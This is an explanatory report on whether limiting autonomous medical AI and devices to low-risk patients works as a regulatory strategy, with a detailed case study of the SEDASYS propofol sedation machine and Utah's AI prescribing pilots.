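# Limiting Autonomous Medical AI to Low-Risk Patients: Does Staged Approval Work?

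## What is limited, and why regulators start with low-risk patients

Some medical AI systems can act on a patient without a doctor or nurse approving each action. Regulators often permit this only for patients or cases they judge to be low risk, and plan to widen the permission as evidence comes in. Whether the plan works depends on law, money and habit as well as medicine, because even a system that does well on its first patients needs people to use it, pay for it and limit it to its approved uses.

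On 3 May 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for sale SEDASYS, a machine that gave the fast-acting sedative propofol to people having a colonoscopy or a camera examination of the gullet and stomach. Until then, patients given propofol had normally had an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist at their side. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2013), the machine monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested whether the patient still squeezed a handset when prompted. It automatically reduced the dose when oxygen or breathing began to drop. If they dropped further, it stopped the drug, and only a clinician could restart it or raise the dose.

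The FDA let the machine take over part of an anaesthesiologist's job only for adults with no illness or mild illness, the two healthiest classes on the scale that anaesthesiologists use to grade patients before a procedure. These patients were the least likely to need an anaesthesiologist. The permission did not cover people with severe heart or lung disease.

### When a system counts as autonomous

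An autonomous system's output or action takes effect without a clinician first reviewing that case. An assistive system advises a clinician, who makes the decision. Software that circles a suspicious spot on a scan for a radiologist is assistive. The same software is autonomous if it files a report calling a scan normal and no radiologist looks at the scan, even if a doctor reviews a sample of its reports a week later. SEDASYS was a mixture because it could lower the dose on its own but needed a person to raise it.

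People use the word "autonomous" loosely. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented a trial of Doctronic's software as a test of "autonomous AI". About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so on a strict definition the system was still assistive. The headline of TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) described prescribing "without direct human oversight" in a later Utah trial for acne. That trial may eventually reach this point, but physicians approve every prescription in its first stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

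Utah uses staged autonomy, which means removing human review in steps, with each step depending on results from the one before. A system must reach a numerical result, called an evidence gate, before its limit widens or its supervision drops. In Utah the gate is usually an agreement rate, the share of the AI's decisions that a reviewing clinician accepts. This rate does not measure harm to patients, because a doctor and the AI can agree on a bad prescription or disagree about something trivial. Utah's trials also rely on hard stops, which are fixed rules that make the system halt and pass the case to a person.

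The law also distinguishes between autonomous and assistive software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from FDA oversight. According to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), the exemption covers software that supports a clinician's decision without replacing it, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation. Some assistive software can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review, but the exemption doesn't cover a system that acts before any clinician has reviewed the case.

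### Three kinds of limit

"Low risk" can describe a patient, a task or a set of working conditions, and regulators set limits on all three. They can restrict which patients the system may handle, what it may do (down to a list of permitted drugs), or the setting and supervision it works under. A legal condition on who may use a device or where, such as requiring an anaesthesia professional on site, is called a restriction of use.

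Most real permissions combine limits on which patients the system may treat, what it may do, and how closely physicians supervise it. Under Utah's agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions, the system must hand over any patient who is pregnant or shows signs of suicidality or mania. It may renew existing maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, but may not change a dose or prescribe benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, physicians initially check the system's work before a prescription goes out, and in a later phase they check it afterwards.

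These limits can fail in different ways. A drug list is fairly reliable, because engineers can build software that can't order anything else. A patient limit is only as reliable as the screening, which may depend on what patients type into a form. Supervision depends on busy people staying attentive, and somebody has to pay them for as long as it lasts. Regulators can also loosen one limit while tightening others. Utah's acne trial gives the software a broader task than the state's refill trials do, since it diagnoses a condition and starts a new treatment, but the trial is limited to adults with milder acne and to creams and gels.

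Regulators have been drawing such limits for almost thirty years. AutoPap, a machine that reads cervical smear slides, won FDA approval for first-line screening in May 1998, as CancerNetwork's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy* reported. Software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease followed in 2018, and *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* treats it as the precedent for regulation, liability and payment in autonomous medical AI. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vara obtained the European certification it needed for its software to report normal breast X-rays by itself in 32 countries.

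| System | Year | Limit | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPap (cervical smear slides) | 1998 | Conventional slides that the laboratory has not marked high risk | Up to 25% of slides get no human review; laboratory staff read the rest |
| SEDASYS (sedation) | 2013 | Adults with no illness or mild illness; two examinations; one drug | Machine cuts or stops the drug; clinician sets and raises the dose |
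| IDx-DR (retinal screening) | 2018 | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease | Software gives the screening result; no eye specialist reads the image first |
| Vara (normal breast X-rays) | 2026 | Screening examinations that the software classes as normal | Report goes out without direct review by a radiologist |
| Utah refill trials | 2026 | Renewals of listed drugs; no controlled substances | Physician reviews each renewal first; in a later phase the software sends it straight to the pharmacist |
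| Utah acne trial | 2026 | Adults with mild to moderate acne; treatments applied to the skin | Physicians approve each prescription first; in later stages they review afterwards |

Unlike the others, AutoPap and Vara choose which cases no person will review. With AutoPap, the laboratory first sets aside the slides it has marked high risk, and the machine sorts the rest.

### How the FDA admits a device

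The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much a company has to prove. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the main routes to market.

Premarket approval, the route SEDASYS took, is the most demanding. It applies to class III devices, which support life, are implanted, or carry a potential for unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The company must supply scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

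Most class II devices, and a few in class I, go through 510(k) clearance instead. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. This often requires no clinical trial, and Sandalow and colleagues note that many AI tools have come to market this way.

De Novo classification is for devices that pose only low or moderate risk but are new in kind and so have no predicate. IDx-DR took this route. If the FDA refuses the request, the device stays in class III and the company may not sell it. If the FDA grants the request, the device can become the predicate for later 510(k) applications, as FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains. A first, narrow permission can therefore shape later ones. Each new device has to resemble an earlier one, but small differences can add up over a long chain of devices. This is one way that label creep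 can occur, the gradual widening of what a product is approved or used for without evidence that matches the new use.

The FDA defends the lighter routes in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, arguing that more oversight than a device needs would delay patients' access and pull staff away from high-risk products. Starting with low-risk patients applies much the same reasoning within a single product.

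Regulators set these limits through the indications for use, the part of an approval that states which patients, conditions and procedures a device is for. The indications are narrower than the intended use, or general purpose. For SEDASYS, the intended use was sedation with propofol, and the indications specified the patients' age and health class and the two examinations. FDA's *PMA Labeling* ties the indications to the studies in the application, so a company that has tested its machine only on healthy adults can expect permission for healthy adults only. The FDA may also require the company to carry out a post-approval study once the product is on sale.

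### Products and practice

The FDA regulates medical devices but, for the most part, not how doctors use them. This division dates from 1976. Before then, the FDA could act against a dangerous device only once it was on the market, and some states, most notably California, had their own approval rules. Thomason, Bucshon and colleagues (2026), in *The history of state preemption and medical device regulation*, report that a government committee linked devices to 751 deaths and more than 10,000 injuries over ten years. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments, which made the FDA responsible for reviewing devices, barred states from adding their own safety requirements, and left the use of devices in medical practice to the states.

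The Federation of State Medical Boards, quoted in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, traces that last part to the Tenth Amendment, under which the states make the laws that protect health and safety. Congress put a similar restraint into the device law. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in that law limits a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device on a patient for any condition, although the FDA can still restrict how companies sell, distribute and label it. Doctors are therefore generally free to use an approved product off-label, meaning on patients or for purposes outside its indications.

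It is disputed whether software that prescribes counts as medical practice, which states regulate, or as a device, which the FDA regulates. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of medical practice, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The physician Eric Bressman argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the software meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance, though he calls the legal picture unsettled at best. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, and it plans to leave AI prescribing tools alone for now, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

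The kind of limit a company gets depends on the regulator. An FDA indication stays the same until the company applies to change it. Utah suspends a state rule for one company and one product, initially for twelve months, and may end the arrangement at any time. The permission lapses unless officials renew it, which gives them a regular occasion to review the results.

### The argument for starting small

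Officials in Utah say they are less willing to test a system when the harm from a wrong answer would be more severe or harder to undo. They rule nothing out permanently, but they ask for more evidence as the risk rises. Trials advance "on evidence, not on schedule", according to the Utah Office of AI Policy.

Spelled out, the case for staging has five premises:

1. Errors cost less in low-risk patients.
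2. Use in those patients yields evidence about the system.
3. That evidence bears on the next group of patients.
4. The limit holds in the meantime.
5. The product survives long enough for someone to collect the evidence.

If all five premises hold, a regulator learns what it needs to know with less harm than if it had approved the AI for everyone at once, and patients get some benefit sooner than if it had waited for proof covering everyone. Any of the five can fail, and the record of medical devices provides evidence on each. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

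The expected harm per patient is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage the error does, and a group can be low on one and not on the other. Healthy adults are low risk when their oxygen drops briefly because they will probably recover. Women whose breast X-rays look normal are low risk because few of them have cancer, but a wrong "normal" may be very harmful to one who does.

Low-risk patients have few bad outcomes, which makes it hard to gather evidence about a machine's safety. If the expected rate of serious harm is one in 10,000 healthy patients, a machine with twice that rate would still probably complete 1,000 cases without causing any. The most awkward feature of the strategy is that the safer the first group is, the less it resembles the next one, so the results may not carry over. For example, sedating people with healthy lungs teaches little about sedating people whose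 lungs are failing.

Bressman makes the more basic objection that developers should measure the risks of AI prescribing before anyone deploys it. He accuses regulators of letting companies define their own benchmarks, deploy, and promise to study performance later. Utah's office replies that companies may propose benchmarks, but that it and the licensing regulator must approve them. The deeper disagreement is over whether limited use counts as testing or release. It looks like testing as long as the system is actually supervised and used only for the patients it started with. But its use could spread, because doctors may lawfully use products off-label and a company with a narrow permission has an incentive to seek more customers.

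Staged approval may also fail because the company runs out of money before its device reaches higher-risk patients. A tight limit protects patients partly by reducing how many are exposed to the device, which also shrinks the company's market. If sales to low-risk patients cannot cover the device's cost, the company will withdraw it and never collect evidence about other patients.

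## A complete case: the SEDASYS sedation machine

Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, spent eleven years getting SEDASYS approved, then sold it for about a year and a half. When the company gave up on it in March 2016, the studies that might have led to looser restrictions on the machine had barely begun.

Ethicon designed the machine to let a gastroenterologist and a nurse use propofol by themselves, while guarding against an overdose. Propofol works quickly and wears off quickly, but it can also stop a patient breathing, and its US label limits it to people trained in general anaesthesia. A gastroenterologist working without such a person normally used midazolam and an opioid instead, which a nurse could give but which left patients drowsy for longer. More and more doctors brought in an anaesthesia professional. According to RAND Corporation figures quoted in *Anesthesia Use for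 Colonoscopy Attracts New Scrutiny* (Ready, 2016), anaesthesia services were part of about 14% of colonoscopies in 2003 and close to 50% in 2013.

### How the machine worked

The doctor chose a starting dose rate, capped at 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The machine calculated a loading dose from that rate and the patient's weight, pumped it in over three minutes, and then continued at the chosen rate. It ran the handset test every few minutes, and a late or missing squeeze limited how far anyone could raise the rate. Even with an alert patient, the machine enforced a three-minute wait between increases. If a patient was deaf or had severe arthritis, the nurse checked for a response and entered the result.

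The FDA's summary of the evidence gives the blood-oxygen levels at which the machine acted:

- Below 96%, it raised the flow of oxygen to the patient from 2 to 8 litres a minute.
- At 92%, it sounded a yellow alarm and paused the propofol. Once the level recovered, it resumed at a lower rate.
- At 88%, it raised the oxygen flow to 12 litres a minute.
- At 85%, it sounded a red alarm and stopped the propofol until a clinician restarted it.

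Slow or absent breathing set off the same pair of alarms. An abnormal heart rate or blood pressure set off an alarm, but the machine kept giving the drug because propofol is often not the cause. For example, blood pressure can fall in a reflex faint, and cutting the sedative may be the wrong response.

The safeguards did not fully cover extra doses. If the patient was uncomfortable, the clinician could press a button to give another 0.25 milligrams of propofol per kilogram. The machine enforced a 90-second wait between these doses, but it did not block them when the patient had low oxygen, paused in breathing or failed to answer a prompt. At most, it showed the clinician a warning. In the main trial, staff used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these extra doses made up 27% of all the propofol that patients received. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017), however, write in *One year experience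 with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* that low oxygen or poor responsiveness did block extra doses. The account given above is the FDA's, and it is more likely to be right about the approved design because it appears in both the agency's description of the device and its analysis of the trial.

Journalists called SEDASYS a robot anaesthesiologist, which oversold a machine that needed a nurse to watch the patient throughout.

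### The main trial

Ethicon first approached the FDA in February 2002. Two small studies followed, in the United States and Belgium, with 96 patients in all. An anaesthesiologist operated the machine for the first half, and a gastroenterologist and nurse operated it for the second half while an anaesthesiologist stood by. The results were good enough for the main trial to go ahead with no anaesthesiologist in the room, so the company had already tried staged autonomy on a small scale.

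The main trial ran from March to October 2007 at eight sites. Investigators randomly assigned 1,000 patients to SEDASYS (496) or to the usual midazolam and opioid (504). In both groups, a nurse with no training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. No patient received propofol from an anaesthesia professional, so the results cannot show whether the machine was as safe as the professionals it would replace.

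The main outcome was a score that combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's oxygen level fell below 90%, with lower scores being better. The score multiplies the percentage points below 90% by the seconds spent there, so a patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score 5 × 20 = 100.

| | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, usual drugs |
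|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 358 | 363 | 138 | 141 |
| Mean low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Mean minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctors' satisfaction (out of 100) | 92.4 | 75.8 | 92.1 | 77.0 |

For colonoscopy, the machine did clearly better than the usual drugs on the main outcome (p = 0.004). It also did better for upper endoscopy, the examination of the gullet and stomach, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.315). Two of the eight sites accounted for about four-fifths of the low-oxygen total among colonoscopy patients on the usual drugs, which suggests that local practice mattered a great deal. The colonoscopy result still held when the FDA left those two sites out.

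The lower oxygen score may overstate how much safer the sedation was. Patients stopped breathing about as often in both groups. The machine automatically raised the oxygen flow when a patient's oxygen level fell, while the protocol guaranteed the other patients only 2 litres a minute. Some of the machine's advantage probably came from this extra oxygen. It benefits patients, but a hospital could provide it without automating the sedative.

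The worst result for Ethicon was over-sedation. The aim was moderate sedation, in which a patient still responds to speech or touch. Twelve SEDASYS patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended at some point, against five (1.0%) on the usual drugs, and some did not react even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. If the two methods were equally prone to this, a gap at least that large would occur by chance a little under one time in ten. None of the SEDASYS patients died or were admitted to hospital, and the one patient who needed bag-and-mask ventilation was in the group given the usual drugs.

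The investigators accepted patients in classes I to III on the anaesthesiologists' scale, where class III means severe illness, but the FDA approved the machine only for classes I and II. The trial included 28 class III patients, 18 of them on the machine, too few to support a claim about sicker people. In other ways the approval was broader than the evidence. The investigators excluded people with diagnosed sleep apnoea or a body mass index of 35 or more, both of which can make breathing under sedation harder, but the FDA's summary lists neither as a contraindication.

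### The anaesthesiologists' objections

The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed the machine before an FDA advisory panel in May 2009. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, the society's complaints included a lack of safety data, the machine's limited ability to measure oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The society's members stood to lose work if the machine succeeded.

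The trial gave the most support to the complaint about loss of consciousness. The machine did not prevent it, and because it controls only a drug and oxygen, it cannot lift a patient's chin or open a blocked airway. The complaint about thin data was also fair. No serious harm among 496 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about one in 165, which would be alarming for a routine screening test. The complaint about measurement has less support, since the machine's patients had fewer episodes of low oxygen. But the trial used the same kind of oxygen sensor to score its main outcome, so it could not really settle the point.

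Not all anaesthesiologists opposed the machine. Steven Shafer, a Stanford anaesthesiologist, chaired the panel of anaesthesiologists that guided its development (KevinMD, 2013). After the FDA approved it, the society set up a committee to review the restrictions and planned talks with Johnson & Johnson about supervision and training, according to Becker's ASC Review. The society later issued guidelines for using the machine.

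### From rejection to staged approval

The advisory panel voted 8–2 for approval with conditions. Its members unanimously wanted one person in the room to do nothing but manage the sedation, and they backed special training, a controlled launch and a study after the machine went on sale. They also voted 6–4 to exclude patients over 70, but the FDA and Ethicon dropped the age limit and relied instead on the health classes that anaesthesiologists use. Nobody seconded a proposed condition that would have excluded upper endoscopy.

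FDA staff were harder to persuade than the panel. In February 2010 they told Ethicon that its data did not give reasonable assurance of safety, and in October they formally denied approval, as FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011) records. Europe and Canada had approved the machine that May. Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal two weeks before a hearing in December 2011 because the FDA had agreed to review the application again, according to the Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*.

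The FDA still had three concerns. It saw the over-sedation in the trial as a reason not to let more kinds of staff give propofol. Nobody had tested whether Ethicon's proposed training programme for those staff, or its proposed course in managing a blocked airway, improved results for patients.

Ethicon did not have to run another trial before approval. An independent body, the International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists, developed a new training programme with simulated emergencies. The FDA restricted use of the machine to sites with an anaesthesia professional present and free to respond in an emergency, and it expected Ethicon to write this restriction into its contract with every hospital or clinic. Two post-approval studies were to test whether the machine was safe without that person nearby.

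The first study would test whether trained staff responded properly to alarms in 866 patients. One confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. The second would count how often an anaesthesia professional had to rescue a patient's breathing. It would follow 7,430 patients, a number chosen to give 99% confidence that this happened no more than once per 1,000 patients. One rescue that investigators traced to poor training, or two rescues for any reason, would also keep the restriction in place.

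These evidence gates were strict and unusually clear. The company knew before its first sale what result it needed and what would count as failure. But the gates applied only to the on-site rule. Success would have allowed the machine to be used in clinics with no anaesthesia professional, but it would not have extended the indications to sicker patients or a third procedure.

FDA's *Post-Approval Studies (PAS) Database* lists both studies as terminated, so the on-site rule stayed in force for as long as the product was on the market. The alarm study had enrolled 51 patients, about 6% of its target, at one site, according to Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*, a copy of its US trial registry entry.

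### A year of routine use in Seattle

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Virginia Mason, a medical centre in Seattle that began using the machine in September 2014. By December it had seven machines and used them for nearly all its low-risk endoscopies. Lin and colleagues reported on 2,677 colonoscopies from the first year. Five of the researchers had been consultants for SEDASYS.

Doctors completed 98.8% of the colonoscopies, about the same as with midazolam and fentanyl the year before. Patients spent 31 minutes in the recovery room on average, down from nearly 46, and 83% arrived there awake, up from 49%. The hospital cut recovery-room overtime by about a third, saving more than $14,000 a month. Nurses were nervous at first but became the machine's strongest supporters.

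Colonoscopy patients had few complications. Twenty had a mild drop in oxygen, 21 had low blood pressure without symptoms, and four became very agitated or uncomfortable because they were not sedated enough. Two patients needed mask ventilation for less than a minute. In one of those cases the doctor called an anaesthesiologist, who found the patient already recovering and did nothing. The paper reports no serious complications from sedation, but its definition of a serious event includes any heart or breathing problem that leads to mask ventilation, so those two cases meet it. The study had no complication records for the earlier patients, so the rates could not be compared.

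Upper endoscopy went less smoothly. *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2019) describes 926 upper endoscopies in which the hospital used the machine that same year. Fifteen patients (1.6%) became very agitated from too little sedation, and six (0.6%) needed brief mask ventilation. Both rates were roughly ten times those for colonoscopy.

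The FDA based its findings mainly on colonoscopy because it expected longer sedation to reveal more problems. But the machine performed worse in upper endoscopy, even though the procedure was shorter and the patients were about as healthy. An upper endoscopy in Seattle took under seven minutes on average. The machine needed three minutes for its loading dose, and staff then had to wait three more between increases, which left little time to correct a dose that was too low except with the extra-dose button. Being at low risk in general did not make these patients easy to sedate with this device.

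The hospital mostly kept to the limits. It sent sicker patients to a different unit and excluded anyone with chronic obstructive lung disease or heart failure. Still, 1.4% of the colonoscopy patients, or about 37 people, were in class III, which made their treatment off-label. According to the paper, these patients had conditions such as kidney or liver disease that should not have affected sedation. The hospital also accepted patients with a body mass index up to 40, well above the trial's cut-off.

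Virginia Mason sedated 3,603 patients with the machine in twelve months, so two or three hospitals like it could have supplied the 7,430 patients for the FDA's larger study in about a year. The machine might also have passed that study, since no anaesthesia professional had to rescue any of the colonoscopy patients it sedated at Virginia Mason. Ethicon's difficulty was that hardly any other hospital wanted the machine.

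### Why so few hospitals bought it

When the FDA approved SEDASYS, Ethicon estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for the two procedures, according to Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013). Gizmodo reported that four hospitals were using the machine by mid-2015. It was recalled that year after some staff cleaned the control unit with disinfectants that the instructions did not list and the plastic degraded. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* lists four states where Ethicon had distributed the machine, and RecallCheck's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System, SEDPRU01* puts the number of units at 14. If those were all the control units in use, Virginia Mason had half of them.

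Ethicon said it left the business to put its money into "high growth and strategic portfolio opportunities", and that safety played no part. Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reported that the decision came soon after Johnson & Johnson announced about 3,000 job cuts in its device business. The restructuring is well documented and helps explain the timing, but it does not explain the weak sales. A company looking for growth would hardly have dropped a machine that was selling well.

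Sedation by an anaesthesia professional cost about $2,000 per procedure, against $150 to $200 with the machine, according to Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016). Much of the saving would go to insurers and patients, however, while Ethicon planned to charge hospitals and clinics about $150 for each use, as Robohub's *SEDASYS* (2013) reported. Some gastroenterology practices also made money from anaesthesia services, so the machine would have replaced that income with an expense. Lin and colleagues say these incentives limited the number of practices willing to invest. Their paper and a journal editorial that Ready quotes document the incentives, but how many sales Ethicon lost because of them is an inference.

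The rule requiring anaesthesia staff on site is in the approval itself, but its effect on sales is also inferred. It probably added little expense at Virginia Mason, because a large hospital has anaesthesia staff in the building anyway. Small endoscopy clinics without such staff had the most to gain from SEDASYS, but the rule made it least attractive to them, because they would have had to pay for the person the machine was supposed to make unnecessary. A clinic that already had an anaesthesia professional could ask that person to give the propofol and bill for it.

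Doctors and patients increasingly wanted patients fully asleep, but the approval allowed moderate sedation at most. Before the launch, Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (*SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, 2014) warned that endoscopy often requires deep sedation and that the machine might even raise costs. Mahmoud and Mason (*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, 2018) later gave three reasons the machine failed: it was limited to moderate sedation, it could only lower the dose, and its dosing was too slow for most upper endoscopies. The Seattle results fit the point about upper endoscopy well. But moderate sedation was good enough for colonoscopy there, at a hospital that wanted the machine to work, with only four of 2,677 patients badly under-sedated. Other hospitals may have had patients and doctors with different expectations.

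NCSES's *Case study*, a short post-mortem from the US government's science statistics agency, attributes the failure partly to narrow indications that limited the machine to too few procedures. This is the least convincing explanation, because the FDA had allowed a market of 15 million potential patients and four hospitals had not come close to exhausting it. A broader label might have helped a hospital spread its costs, but it would not have changed who collected the anaesthesia fees.

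**Professional opposition.** The same post-mortem lists the anaesthesiologists' opposition first, and Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions "tremendous pushback". The opposition was real, but there is less evidence that it stopped hospitals from buying the machine. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who directed anaesthesia services at the University of Chicago, told Ready that he had been ready to try it when Ethicon withdrew it. He was not sure, however, that savings on anaesthesia would cover the disposable pads and drug cartridges that hospitals had to buy from the company. Opposition may have mattered more before approval, since the society's main safety argument matched the FDA's first reason for refusing. But the FDA knew that twelve patients in the trial had been over-sedated, and could have reached the same view without the society.

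Fees and the on-site rule seem the most likely main causes, made worse by the limit to moderate sedation. Together they can explain why the machine worked well in one large hospital and sold almost nowhere else. Delay added to the problem, because Ethicon waited more than five years for approval after filing in March 2008, and in that time anaesthesia services spread to close to half of all colonoscopies. Each year, more practices had built their schedules and income around the people the machine was supposed to replace.

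Late in 2016, Virginia Mason replaced SEDASYS with ordinary programmable drug pumps, keeping the same dosing and safety protocol but having a nurse control the propofol. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2021), in *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation*, reported on 3,331 patients treated this way. Four needed brief mask ventilation, compared with eight of the 3,603 treated with SEDASYS, and recovery was faster with the pumps. The numbers are too small to show that the pumps were safer, but they suggest that trained nurses, careful patient selection and a good protocol accounted for much of the safety seen with SEDASYS.

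Lee, Nagra and colleagues describe in *Nurse-Administered Propofol Continuous Infusion Sedation for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* how the hospital later used the pumps on people who are difficult to sedate, including long-term users of alcohol or opioids. The hospital moved on to these harder patients by using propofol off-label, and did not have to meet either of the FDA's evidence requirements to do so.

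## Deciding who counts as low risk

The approval for SEDASYS covered the two healthiest classes on the anaesthesiologists' scale, so someone had to classify each patient before the machine could start. According to the FDA's summary, the endoscopist did this in the main trial, although endoscopists specialise in the digestive system rather than anaesthesia. SEDASYS could react when a patient's oxygen fell, but it could not identify a patient whose heart disease should have ruled out its use.

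Many limits on autonomous systems work like this. A person or a questionnaire applies a rule, and the machine handles everyone who passes. (Some systems score the cases themselves, which brings separate problems.)

### What "low risk" can mean

Regulators and companies call a patient low risk because the patient is healthy, the case is easy, or a mistake would do only minor harm or harm that a doctor could undo. These reasons often apply to the same patient, so they are easy to confuse.

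A regulator who looked only at a patient's health, or only at how simple the decision was, would let software prescribe isotretinoin to a healthy 25-year-old woman with severe acne that creams have not cleared. The choice of drug is fairly easy, since isotretinoin is a standard treatment for acne like hers. But it causes severe birth defects, and if she is pregnant and nobody has checked, the mistake is irreversible. In its acne trial, Utah forbids software from prescribing isotretinoin.

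The opposite case is a man with failing kidneys and a few spots on his chin. He is seriously ill, but his acne is an easy case and a poor choice of cream would probably do him little harm. Utah's trial excludes him too, because he has organ impairment.

Prescription renewals can also look safer than they are. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats, and renewing it is simple if the patient has taken the same dose for years. But it can trigger a fatal heart rhythm in someone who has had a heart attack since the last prescription. Doctronic's list of permitted drugs originally included flecainide, but the Utah Office of AI Policy says the list no longer includes it or butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

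The American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, called ASA physical status, dates from 1940–1941. According to *The Relationship Between the American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, its designers wanted a common vocabulary for collecting statistics. They meant it to describe a patient's condition before surgery and did not intend it to predict how risky an operation would be for that person. The scale doesn't account for the procedure, which is one reason SEDASYS could have more trouble with upper endoscopy than with colonoscopy in about equally healthy patients.

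### The rules in use

The SEDASYS limit fell between class II on the ASA scale, mild disease, and class III, severe disease, and the definitions leave the doctor to decide where one ends and the other begins. Class IV patients have disease that constantly threatens life. (Classes V and VI cover dying and brain-dead patients.)

The rest of the SEDASYS label was easier to apply. It ruled out pregnant and breastfeeding women, anyone with a full stomach, and anyone allergic to eggs, soy, propofol or fentanyl. Age limits are easier still, because staff need only a date of birth, but they are crude. The FDA's advisers proposed a cut-off of 70, which would have excluded a fit 75-year-old but allowed a frail 65-year-old.

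Some rules exclude people with a known disease. IDx-DR's rule excludes people already diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, and the SEDASYS trial excluded people already diagnosed with sleep apnoea. These rules miss people whose disease hasn't been diagnosed, such as someone with sleep apnoea who has never had a sleep test. They can also miss diagnosed cases. One patient in the SEDASYS trial, in the group given the usual drugs, turned out to have a history of sleep apnoea and did not complete the study.

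In Utah's acne trial, reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 5 October 2026), Nolla Health's software may treat only adults, and only with skin treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must block or hand over anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, has a known reason not to take the drugs, or has severe acne. Utah defines severe acne as a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that dermatologists normally use to grade acne by eye. But Utah also lets the software do the grading, so the severity exclusion partly relies on the system it is supposed to restrict.

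These exclusions are also easier to change than an FDA label. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the safety rules are in the company's proposal, which the company or the office's director can amend if all parties sign.

The conditions that require Legion Health's psychiatric software to hand a patient over to a human include mania, a report of severe side effects and a request for a human, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Mania is probably the hardest of all the conditions to detect, because a person who is becoming manic may feel unusually well and say so.

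### How consistently doctors assign ASA class

Researchers usually measure agreement between doctors with a statistic called kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two doctors agree on 70% of patients and would agree on 40% by chance alone, κ is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Some studies use a weighted κ, which counts ratings that are close but not identical as partial agreement.

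Doubts about the ASA scale go back decades. In *ASA physical status classifications* (1978), 255 anaesthesiologists classified ten hypothetical patients and, on average, rated only 5.9 of them consistently. They disagreed most over age, obesity, anaemia and previous heart attacks.

Later studies of real patients suggest that anaesthesia staff can agree quite well, particularly if they have examples. Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues (2020), in *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class*, gave staff at a Texas hospital a list of worked examples. Agreement (kappa) between the rating before surgery and the rating on the day rose from 0.62 to 0.85.

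Agreement between specialties is much worse. *Clinical agreement in the American Society of Anesthesiologists physical status classification* (Knuf, Maani and Cummings, 2018) compared ratings at a military hospital. Two sets of anaesthesia ratings agreed closely (κ = 0.86), but internal medicine ratings matched either set little better than chance (κ = 0.16 and 0.17).

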